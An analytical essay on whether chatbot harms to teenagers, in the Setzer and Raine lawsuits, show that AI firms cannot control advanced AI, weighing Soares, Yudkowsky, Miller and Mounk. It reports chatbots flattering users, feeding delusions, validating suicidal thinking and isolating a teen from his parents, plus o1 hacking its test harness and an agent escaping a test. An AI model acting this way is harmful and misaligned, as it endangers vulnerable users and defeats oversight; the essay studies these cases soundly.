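# Do teen chatbot harms show that AI companies cannot control their models?

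## The cases and the ideas behind the dispute

Chatbots have encouraged teenagers' suicidal thoughts, flattered teenagers and spoken to them sexually. Since 2025, some AI safety advocates have argued that companies that cannot stop this could not control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that surpasses humans at all intellectual tasks. These advocates are people and groups who campaign mainly on catastrophic or extinction risk from advanced AI. The dispute is about whether a failure to control today's products implies a failure to control a far more capable system.

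People in this dispute most often cite two deaths in the United States. Both led to lawsuits, and a parent from each family testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where people chat with "Characters", most of them made by other users. His mother, the lawyer Megan Garcia, told senators that his chatbot took part in sexual role play with him, presented itself as his romantic partner and claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, according to NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*. She said that it never suggested he turn to his family or a professional when he brought up suicidal thoughts, and that it urged him to "come home" on the last night of his life.

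Taken alone, those two words are romantic role play and do not mention death. Garcia reads them more darkly because her son had already written about suicide on the platform, so judging her reading requires the earlier conversation as well as the last message.

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders and Google in federal court. The defence argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars courts from regulating a chatbot's output through injury suits. Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead in May 2025 and declined to rule that the chatbot's replies count as speech, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. Outside court, a spokesperson told NPR that the company had invested heavily in safety, had built a separate version for under-18s, and now showed a notice in every chat that a Character is not a real person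 and that its words are fiction.

The case settled before reaching a jury. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, dates the settlement to 2025 and reports that Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. The case produced one early ruling, that the claims could proceed, and no finding on whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

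### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for help with homework, and over the following months he began discussing his mental health with it. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his phone after his death. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

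The family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), alleges that GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thinking, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions. His father read the senators some of the chatbot's replies, including one he cited to show how ChatGPT drew his son away from his parents: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." He also testified that the chatbot offered to write a suicide note.

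Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. OpenAI's own systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. The six-to-one ratio is limited evidence of harm, since the count would include any reply that urged Adam to call a suicide helpline as well as any harmful one. The 377 flags matter more because, if the figure is right, OpenAI's software was detecting signs of danger while the conversations went on. The family alleges that the company's systems never cut those conversations off.

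OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT" and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI added that Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company also blamed Adam's misuse of the platform.

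These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because months of conversation can contain both a hundred referrals to help and the passages that the family quotes. Arshad describes this mixture, with crisis resources in some replies and none in many others. The two sides actually disagree about which replies mattered and whether Adam would have died without them. The public has mostly seen excerpts chosen by one side or the other, which are a poor basis for deciding either point.

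The Raines' suit has not reached a verdict. Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with eleven other suits over ChatGPT in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026), and paused all twelve until a single trial judge could take them on. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. California's Judicial Council then ordered the coordination, with San Francisco as the venue, according to the *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents many of the plaintiffs.

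The number of cases has kept growing. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported from a July hearing that the roughly two dozen suits could grow to 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. On 1 December, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) put the number of suits at 33.

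State governments are also suing OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida filed one in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, many of them to parents. The complaints cite risks to children and also "rogue" AI agents that allegedly committed computer crimes against their users' intentions. The attorneys general thus raise both concerns that the inference connects, harm to children and control of AI, but as consumer-protection claims about today's products.

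### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

Nobody at either company wrote the replies the two boys read. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next word fragment in an enormous body of text. To predict well, the network has to reproduce the patterns of every kind of writing in that text, including love scenes and despairing forum posts. At this stage, it will continue a passage in whatever direction the passage is already going.

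Training on human feedback comes next. Developers adjust the model towards answers that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second network that gives every answer a score *r*, chosen so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

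This procedure can magnify a small preference. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot starts out giving each answer equally often. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the mathematically best strategy raises those odds to the power of 1/0.1, or 10. Since 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, the chatbot ends up flattering about 98% of the time. Real training involves more than two possible answers and does not reach this optimum, but it can still turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in a model. The habit in this example is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

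Developers then add instructions and filters. The instructions are text that the model receives before the user's messages, and on Character.AI the user who creates a Character supplies some of that text. Instructions make some replies more likely but don't guarantee any of them. The conversation also affects which replies are likely, because the model processes the earlier messages before producing each reply, so weeks of affection or gloom make similar replies more likely. Filters are separate programs that scan messages for prohibited content, and they trigger only the actions that developers have connected to them. A filter can flag a message without ending the chat or alerting a parent, which is how a conversation could continue uninterrupted despite 377 flags. Filters are one kind of safeguard, a measure that companies add to prevent harmful output. Others include refusal training,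 crisis referrals, age checks and parental alerts.

A companion chatbot is one designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. Character.AI built its product for that purpose. OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool, but Adam Raine came to use it as a companion.

Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. An alignment failure is behaviour that results from training and departs from what the developers intended. So if a company wants a warm, engaging chatbot and gets one, the product may hurt a child without any alignment failure. The Raines, for example, allege "deliberate design choices".

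Loss of control, by contrast, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Nothing in either case fits that description. OpenAI could have switched off GPT-4o on any day of Adam Raine's conversations. Since neither death is an example of loss of control, AI safety advocates who cite them as evidence about that danger need to explain the connection.

### Three harms that people often run together

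Encouragement of suicide, sycophantic validation and sexualized talk with minors have different causes, and they support different conclusions about whether a company controls its model. News reports and campaign material tend to treat them as one problem.

Encouraging suicide comes closest to a clear alignment failure. OpenAI said in 2025 that it trains ChatGPT to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help. If ChatGPT instead pushes a teenager towards suicide, or talks him out of telling his parents, it has done the opposite of what OpenAI says it trained the model to do.

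Sycophantic validation is harder to identify because no single message has to break a rule. Matthew Raine described ChatGPT as "always available, always validating", and each validating reply might look kind by itself. In a newer case, Charbel Habib is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, he says that ChatGPT led the boy to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for forbidden words would not catch either term, and if the father's account is right, the harm came from where the conversation was heading.

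Whether sexualized talk is acceptable depends on the user's age. A company may allow romantic role play between an adult and a chatbot but forbid the same text when the user is 14. If the company does not know or check the user's age, the model can follow its instructions perfectly and still do harm. In September 2025, five months after Adam Raine's death, an OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company was still "building towards" a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. Such failures resemble a shop selling alcohol without asking for identification, and they reveal fairly little about whether anyone can steer a neural network.

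The two best-known cases mix these harms. Garcia mainly alleges sexual role play and the absence of any referral to help, while the Raines mainly allege validation and encouragement. The Raine logs offer the strongest evidence for anyone drawing conclusions about superintelligence from these cases, but that person must also account for the hundred referrals to help that OpenAI cites.

### How common the harms are, and what causes them

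OpenAI published the most widely quoted figures in October 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million people a week, have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

Both numbers are uncertain. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement could change the results considerably. If an automatic detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand healthy users, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. An insensitive detector would miss people instead. The estimates also cover users of all ages, so they don't show how many teenagers are affected.

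Even exact counts would not show whether chatbots cause mental health crises. The lawyers who petitioned the Superior Court of California to group the ChatGPT suits wrote that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". OpenAI's figures cannot support that claim. Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mental health, some of ChatGPT's 800 million users would be in crisis in any given week, and some of those would write to it about their crisis because it is free, private and available at any hour. The count would still be well above zero. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to the number, a researcher would have to compare its users with similar people who do not use it, or follow the same people from before they started. The figures do not exonerate OpenAI either, because they record only what users wrote. A user in the 1.2 million may have received a good, useless or dangerous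 reply.

Individual cases present the same difficulty. A chat log records what the chatbot produced and when, but it cannot be used to establish what would have happened to the same boy without the chatbot. OpenAI's point about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant but does not clear the company, since a bad reply could do the most harm to people already at risk. Under California law, a plaintiff who claims negligence generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not its sole cause, and a court could find that a prior illness and a chatbot were both substantial factors.

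Someone arguing that OpenAI failed to control its model has to show only that the model produced replies the company had tried to prevent. The chat logs can be enough to show this, even if the cause of death remains unresolved. A family suing over a death has to prove more, because it must show that the chatbot's replies contributed to the death.

Evidence on adolescents is mostly about exposure. NPR cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's digital safety non-profit, which found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and more than half used one a few times a month. That survey and another by Aura, a digital safety company, found that nearly one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships, including friendships and romantic or sexual role play. Aura also found that sexual or romantic role play was three times as common as homework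 help. These numbers make it hard to dismiss the two cases as freak uses of the technology, but they don't show how often such use ends badly.

There is reason to expect teenagers to be more susceptible than adults. Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology strategy and integration at the American Psychological Association, told the senators that brain development around puberty makes young people unusually sensitive to positive social feedback before they have learned to stop themselves from staying online too long. Sycophantic chatbots supply that feedback without limit, and without the small quarrels through which, Prinstein argued, adolescents learn empathy and compromise. The mechanism is plausible and rests on what psychologists know about adolescents in general. Neither his testimony nor the two surveys measure how much harm chatbots do in this way, or to how many teenagers.

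## The argument that these harms show a failure of control

About two weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, Nate Soares told the Guardian that their son's death was a warning about superintelligence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. According to Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025), Soares said that when chatbots engage with teenagers in a way that drives them to suicide, "that is not a behaviour the creators wanted". He called Raine's case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" if AIs became smarter.

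Soares uses "the seed" to mean a gap between what developers ask for and what they get. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, he explained why he expects that gap to grow. Training rewards a model for behaviour that looks right. Many internal tendencies could produce that behaviour, and training may produce one that only partly matches what the developers wanted. The match can look complete while the model is weak and its situations resemble those in training, but it breaks down once the model is capable enough to find options that never came up in training.

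Soares compares this to human taste. Natural selection gave our ancestors a liking for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat fairly well, but the same liking later led their descendants to invent Oreos. Someone watching early humans would have had little reason to predict this, though seeing them gorge on honeycomb might have been a hint. On this view, a chatbot that flatters a troubled user is a similar hint.

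Joseph Miller, the director of the campaign group PauseAI UK, starts from the other well-known death, Sewell Setzer's. In *The Story of AI Might Be This*, Miller (2026) retells Setzer's last conversations and writes that nobody at Character.AI wanted the boy to die. He says that the behaviour of neural networks comes out of training, and that developers find out about it "later, often by accident, often too late". He then asks what hope anyone has of controlling an AI more capable than any human when developers can't reliably stop a chatbot from urging a 14-year-old towards suicide. Miller tells the story as settled fact, although the Garcia case ended before any court had made findings about it.

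Both men base their case on more than chatbot harms to teenagers. MIRI's memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* lists chatbots that encourage suicide or feed delusions among other early signs that the technology is hard to control. It also describes how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after being instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and how OpenAI's o1 model got around a fault in a hacking test by breaking into the software that ran the test.

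### The four premises

Soares and Miller make the argument in interviews and a short essay, and neither sets it out in numbered steps. Their statements reduce to four premises:

1. The companies did not want their chatbots to behave this way.
2. The companies had strong reasons to stop the behaviour, and they tried.
3. The behaviour persisted.
4. Companies will build more capable systems by the same methods, and the failures of those systems may be irreversible.

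The conclusion is that these companies could not control a superintelligence. Premises 1 to 3 are about products already on sale, and only premise 4 is about the future. Someone who accepts the first three and rejects the fourth should conclude that chatbots are defective products that their makers cannot fully repair. That would be a serious problem, but not evidence about superintelligence.

Even together, the premises do not prove the conclusion, because past failures are only evidence about the next attempt. They better support a weaker claim, that nobody has good grounds to trust the companies with a superintelligence. That may be enough for the advocates, since they are arguing about whether to let companies go ahead.

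Premise 1 has to be that Character.AI did not want the chatbot's *behaviour*, meaning the declarations of love, the constant validation and the discouragement from talking to parents. Miller's sentence is about the death, and nobody disputes that the company did not want a customer to die. A cigarette maker doesn't want its customers to die either, but it does want them to smoke. Soares's wording in the Guardian is closer to this premise because it is about what the chatbot did.

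To support premise 2, Miller lists the pressures on companies since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, including lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputations. He adds that they have hired many researchers and made public commitments. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 for the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more specific effort, OpenAI's attempt to reduce sycophancy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, by the company's account, flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Within three days OpenAI had rewritten the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, replacing a direction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI also withdrew the update and changed its training methods.

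This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted less flattery, at least once it had become embarrassing. It is weaker evidence in the case of Adam Raine, who died two weeks before that update came out. Because the repair began in late April, it cannot show that OpenAI was trying and failing to fix the problem while he was using ChatGPT. In his case, premise 2 has to rest on what OpenAI had done earlier, mainly training the model to refer suicidal users to help.

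The supplement supports premise 3 with evidence that sycophancy persisted after the repairs. Most of the press reports of chatbot-linked delusions that it cites appeared after 28 April, an essay from July showed that chatbots still readily fed delusions, and ChatGPT was still flattering users on 19 August. The dates of the press reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because a story printed in June can describe conversations from March. The July essay is better evidence, since it quotes conversations with the chatbots of that time. Yudkowsky and Soares also reproduce OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, released that August, gave sycophantic replies to under 6% of the prompts meant to provoke them, down from 14.5%. So sycophancy "persisted" in the sense that it became less common but did not go away.

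Soares asserts the first half of premise 4 when he tells Greenberg that his forecast applies to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like modern methods". He gives his reason for the second half in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview that the political scientist Yascha Mounk recorded in late 2025. Soares says people usually master a dangerous technology by getting it wrong first. Alchemists poisoned themselves with mercury, early researchers handling radioactive material got cancer, and others learned from them. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. By that standard the chatbot cases are ordinary failures, because OpenAI was still there afterwards to change its product.

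Advocates argue from these premises in three ways. These arguments often appear together, in Miller's case within a single essay, but they rely on different evidence and have different weaknesses.

### "If they cannot control a chatbot"

The simplest version of the argument is Miller's question. The reasoning is that companies have failed to control a weaker system, and a stronger one is at least as hard to control, so they will fail to control that too. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of how neural networks work, which probably explains much of its appeal.

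The argument needs a reason to think that control gets harder as systems improve. Miller says only that many researchers believe this. MIRI gives a reason by quoting OpenAI. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the company's work on the problem, wrote that methods such as training on human feedback depend on people being able to supervise the AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. Adam Raine's father could see at once which replies in his son's chats were terrible, but a rater looking at a superintelligence's plan for a power grid might approve something disastrous because it looked fine. If so, companies are having trouble even with the easy cases, where people can recognize bad output.

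This version of the argument doesn't distinguish between two meanings of "control", preventing every bad reply and being able to correct the system or switch it off. OpenAI never lost the second kind of control over GPT-4o. Preventing every bad reply is also a very high standard for a product of this size. If a chatbot with 800 million weekly users failed badly with only one user in a million each week, it would still fail 800 people a week. A company could therefore have a model that is reliable by most engineering standards and still regularly face terrible cases.

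An advocate can fairly reply that a superintelligence has to meet the higher standard because one failure might be fatal. This reply makes the argument depend more on premise 4. The teen cases show that companies fall short of perfection, but the claim that anything short of perfection is fatal needs separate support.

### Models that state the rule and break it

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on a different observation. When asked whether it should encourage a user's delusions, a chatbot answers that it should not and explains why. Yet hours into a conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality, the same chatbot tells him that he is brilliant and has found something important. A lack of information, the usual excuse for a misbehaving machine, doesn't seem to explain this behavior.

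The supplement makes the point with an imaginary man called John. John agrees that it is bad to inflame psychosis, even in people who are prone to it, and that telling such people they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe would inflame it. Then he tells his vulnerable friends exactly that. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would strongly urge anyone thinking of giving John enormous power not to do so, whatever his reasons and however many other people he helps.

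The example answers the objection that a few hundred stories of illness and heavy chatbot use might be coincidence. Around 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, and by the supplement's figure ChatGPT had nearly 200 million daily users in August 2025, so many users would have become ill anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that John's conduct is bad whether or not his friends would have broken down without him. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the unresolved question of whether a chatbot caused any particular death.

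The case of Allan Brooks comes close to an experiment. A chatbot had drawn him into a delusion, and he began to escape it when he asked another company's chatbot for its opinion. The second chatbot, which had seen none of the earlier conversation, quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. New York Times reporters then tested whether the second chatbot could also come to reinforce delusions, and it did.

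That result supports the claim that a model can recognize this behaviour and still produce it. It also points to a more ordinary explanation than John's. When a person condemns something and then does it, people draw conclusions about his character because he is the same person with the same memories. A chatbot gives its ethical verdict in response to a short, neutral question, but it produces its flattery in response to a transcript many hours long, and long transcripts make a model more likely to continue in the same way.

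Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they suggest that six hours into such a conversation, ChatGPT may in some sense lose access to what it knows. They also suggest that it may be pursuing something other than friendliness, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat tone, though they think it is more likely pursuing a mixture too complicated for anyone to guess. They admit all of this is speculation.

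Which explanation is right matters less for John than for the rest of the argument, because nobody should give great power to a system that forgets its principles under pressure or to one that never had them. But a model that loses track of a rule in long conversations has a reliability problem, which engineers have some idea how to work on. Soares's forecast about superintelligence depends on the stronger claim that training leaves models with drives nobody chose.

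Mounk pressed Soares on this point, using a case Soares had described in which a chatbot discouraged a teenage boy from letting his parents find out about his suicidal thoughts. Soares said that if you show a chatbot that conversation and ask whether this is the right thing to tell a suicidal teenager, it will answer no. He offered this as a general observation about chatbots, not as the result of a test on Adam Raine's conversations.

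Mounk replied that the chatbot's behavior can be explained without assuming that the model has a drive of its own. Companies train chatbots to please users, because pleased users click a thumbs-up, and also give the chatbots safety rules. These aims conflict when a suicidal user wants agreement, and in this case the chatbot wrongly put pleasing the user first. Mounk compared it to a welfare officer torn between helping the person at the desk and following the regulations. The officer's decisions may be inconsistent, but nobody would say that he has a secret agenda.

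Soares answered that a welfare officer would have a very odd motive if he told a teenager to hide suicidal thoughts from his parents because he believed the boy wanted to hear that. He also argued that a model simply seeking approval would have held back from extreme flattery, since users often give it a thumbs-down. In his view, the pattern doesn't look like a compromise between kindness and safety either, because a model balancing the two would mix them, whereas some chatbots have told sleepless, deluded users that they don't need sleep.

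The thumbs-down point is weaker than it sounds. Training can magnify a mild preference among raters, so a chatbot may flatter far more than anyone likes without having any goal beyond high scores. Soares partly accepts this. He called the thumbs-up story "a good hypothesis for how it got here" and said that his claim was about where the model had ended up. He and Mounk therefore agree on most of the causes but disagree about what to call the result. The disagreement matters because, if Mounk is right, a company can fix the problem by making safety outrank pleasing the user, but if Soares is right, new training will mostly replace one set of unintended drives with another.

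Greenberg raised a related doubt, that GPT-5 is plainly under better control than GPT-3 was, which looks like progress. In his answer, Soares compared two theories. On one, companies are learning to make models that care about the right things. On the other, models care about strange things that happen to coincide with the right ones in ordinary use. Both theories predict a chatbot that is helpful nearly all the time, so ordinary helpfulness can't tell them apart. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence:

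new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the drives are strange) / P(evidence if the drives are right)

For everyday helpfulness the fraction is close to 1, so the odds barely change. For a chatbot that steers a boy away from his parents, Soares thinks the fraction is well above 1. The logic is sound, but it compares only two theories. Mounk's theory of conflicting aims also predicts that chatbots will fail with these users, so the failures are only weak evidence for Soares's explanation over Mounk's.

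### Companies in a race

Another version of the argument is about the companies more than the models. In this version, companies under pressure from competitors release systems they do not understand and have not properly tested, and they will do the same with more dangerous ones.

Miller gives the most detail. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies promised to give government safety institutes access to new models before release. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and, according to Miller, gave the UK's AI Security Institute access only after the public had it. Sixty members of Parliament signed a letter of protest. Google said it had kept its commitments, but Miller says it had not. He also writes that OpenAI changed its policy so that it might release a high-risk model if a competitor had already released one.

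Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar argument. He told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that companies have an incentive to rush out products before their rivals do "even if they have the best intentions". He added that reports of teen suicides, inappropriate conversations with minors and major cyberattacks had made many people realize that the danger was already present. He was discussing his institute's latest safety index, in which academics and governance experts graded eight AI companies and gave none of them better than a D for its plans to keep superintelligence safe.

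This version is in tension with premise 2. If companies test too little because they are in a hurry, then the teen cases show what happens when companies do not try hard enough, and are weak evidence of what a careful company could achieve. Miller writes that the harms are not "just negligence" because reliable control is an unsolved scientific problem, but he also complains that companies skip the tests. Both claims can be true, since rushing makes a hard problem harder, but they have different policy implications. If haste is the main cause, laws that slow companies down should largely solve the problem, whereas if the science is missing, extra months of testing may only confirm that no one knows how to control the models reliably.

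The advocates' remedies differ accordingly. Miller asks for mandatory testing before release. Soares, who thinks the science is missing, wants a worldwide ban on progress towards superintelligence. Tegmark told Kulp that he wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies convince experts that a product is safe before they sell it.

Tegmark has since treated the chatbot deaths as a problem that companies could solve if the law made them. In July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he said that companies would make a "massive effort" if they had to show before release that their products do not cause children to commit suicide. He compared this to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects until governments regulated the industry. Because he expects regulation to fix the chatbots, he is not using them to argue that control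 is impossible. His example of losing control was an experimental OpenAI agent that had just broken out of a test and hacked into several other organizations. That agent got past limits that its operators had set, so it is much closer to a loss of control than either boy's conversations.

### What the advocates do not claim

Soares brings up these cases because the behaviour went against the developers' wishes and lasted a long time despite their efforts. Critics often hear the argument as an extrapolation, that chatbots do some harm now and so more powerful AI will do more harm later. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that reading in the supplement, pointing out that AI has also done a lot of good, for example by helping with diagnoses that had stumped doctors. Soares told Greenberg it was "sort of silly" to argue that AIs are bad because they have had some bad effects.

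Miller is less careful, writing that the same flaws that killed Sewell Setzer could lead to a catastrophe for civilization. This is close to the extrapolation that Yudkowsky and Soares disavow, and Soares's own phrase about a seed is easy to read the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies to get this particular problem mostly under control, because chatbot-induced delusions embarrass companies and current methods are good at suppressing visible symptoms. They predict a long series of patches, each hiding one strange behaviour without fixing its cause. A fall in the number of cases would therefore not count against their argument, which raises the question of what evidence would.

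They see the behavior as a local habit that recurs across conversations with no strategy behind it, and they do not accuse chatbots of malice. When ChatGPT had convinced an investment manager of a conspiracy, they note, it did not try to get him to spend his money on recruiting more vulnerable people to talk to it, as a system with a settled aim of collecting admirers might have done.

Yudkowsky and Soares make their most important concession about premise 4. In their page on whether developers are making AIs obedient, they warn against confidently assuming that lessons from today's models will carry over to superintelligence, because a new kind of algorithm might replace the current one or AIs might redesign themselves. They treat present failures as a sample of what current training methods produce, and they base their forecast about superintelligence on theory and the comparison with evolution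 as well as on these failures.

### From deluded adults to teenagers

Most of the people in the supplement's account are adults. They include a father of two who came to see himself as a messiah, a mechanic whom ChatGPT called "the spark bearer", and a woman who stopped taking her schizophrenia medication after ChatGPT persuaded her that her diagnosis was wrong. Soares himself extended the argument to minors in the Guardian and with Mounk. It works better for some of the harms to teenagers than for others.

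The argument is strongest for encouragement of suicide, because a chatbot would almost certainly condemn the worst of the alleged replies if shown them. If the Raines' account is accurate, the model broke a stated rule, which is John's pattern. The referrals to help that OpenAI counts in the same conversations suggest that the model sometimes followed this rule and sometimes broke it, so the contradiction remains. This inconsistency fits Mounk's picture of conflicting aims at least as well as it fits a hidden drive.

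Yudkowsky and Soares describe chatbots validating adults' grandiose beliefs. Validating a teenager's despair is the same behaviour, so their argument extends easily to teenagers. The record of attempts to fix the behaviour also applies, although it starts after Adam Raine's death.

Sexualized talk does not fit this argument well. A chatbot with no information about a user's age can condemn sexual role play with a 14-year-old and then engage in it without contradicting itself. To use the role play in Sewell Setzer's case as an example of a model acting against its own stated judgment, one would first have to show that the conversation revealed his age.

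## Whether the companies could not prevent the behaviour or chose not to

Soares's statement that the creators did not want this behaviour conflicts with the claims of Adam Raine's parents. In the family's *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers write that his death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and call it "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". If they are right, premise 1 is false in one of the two cases that AI safety advocates cite most, because the company got the product it designed.

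The lawyers allege that OpenAI chose five features that make users dependent: a memory that stores personal details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a habit of prolonging conversations, and constant availability. They do not allege that OpenAI wanted a suicidal boy to receive those replies, so the two claims are less opposed than they sound. Their first legal claim, strict product liability, depends on whether the design was defective, so a jury could find for the family without finding that anyone at OpenAI wanted such replies.

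Premise 1 depends on how directly the company chose the behaviour. A company that decided to keep suicidal users talking chose it more directly than one that only decided on a friendly tone.

### The case for choice

The family's most direct evidence is OpenAI's own guidelines for its models. The family's lawyers say that from July 2022 these guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. When mental health came up, the model had to give users room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section on taking extra care. The lawyers argue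 that OpenAI made these changes to protect how often and how long people use the product.

These documents support half of the argument, since they show that OpenAI did decide ChatGPT should stay in such conversations. But the rules also called for referrals to help, and the 2025 version stated that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Offering to write a suicide note, as the family alleges ChatGPT did, breaks that rule. There is also an innocent reason to stay in the conversation, because someone who confides suicidal thoughts and gets a flat refusal may not confide in anyone again. The commercial motive is the lawyers' inference, and they will need internal documents to prove it.

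The lawyers add that Adam's use rose after the February revision, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. This is weak evidence about the effect of the rule change, because his family says his condition was worsening over the same months.

ChatGPT refuses to reproduce the full text of a copyrighted book, and the family alleges that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm in the same way. An automatic stop is crude, but it needs no advance in alignment. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could have prevented many of the later replies and chose not to. But the software that flagged Adam's messages had gaps. By the lawyers' own account, it gave the last photograph he uploaded a self-harm risk score of 0%.

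The family also alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's release. Their lawyers say that Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. Jay Edelson, who represents the family, told Arshad he expects to prove to a jury that the decision raised OpenAI's value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

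More weeks of the same testing might not have helped, however. The complaint cites the report OpenAI published with GPT-5, which also gave scores for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a perfect score on single prompts about self-harm instructions but scored 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested it almost entirely on single prompts and so created an illusion of safety. The scores fit that accusation, but they would also fit if OpenAI had not thought hard enough about how people use its product. On the day the family sued, OpenAI conceded that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The lawyers call this explanation a distraction, because in Adam's logs ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange.

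According to an encyclopedia entry, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company says that Adam misled ChatGPT by pretending his questions were about a character. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's Model Spec required the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended. If both claims are true, OpenAI's own rule made it easy for Adam to mislead the model.

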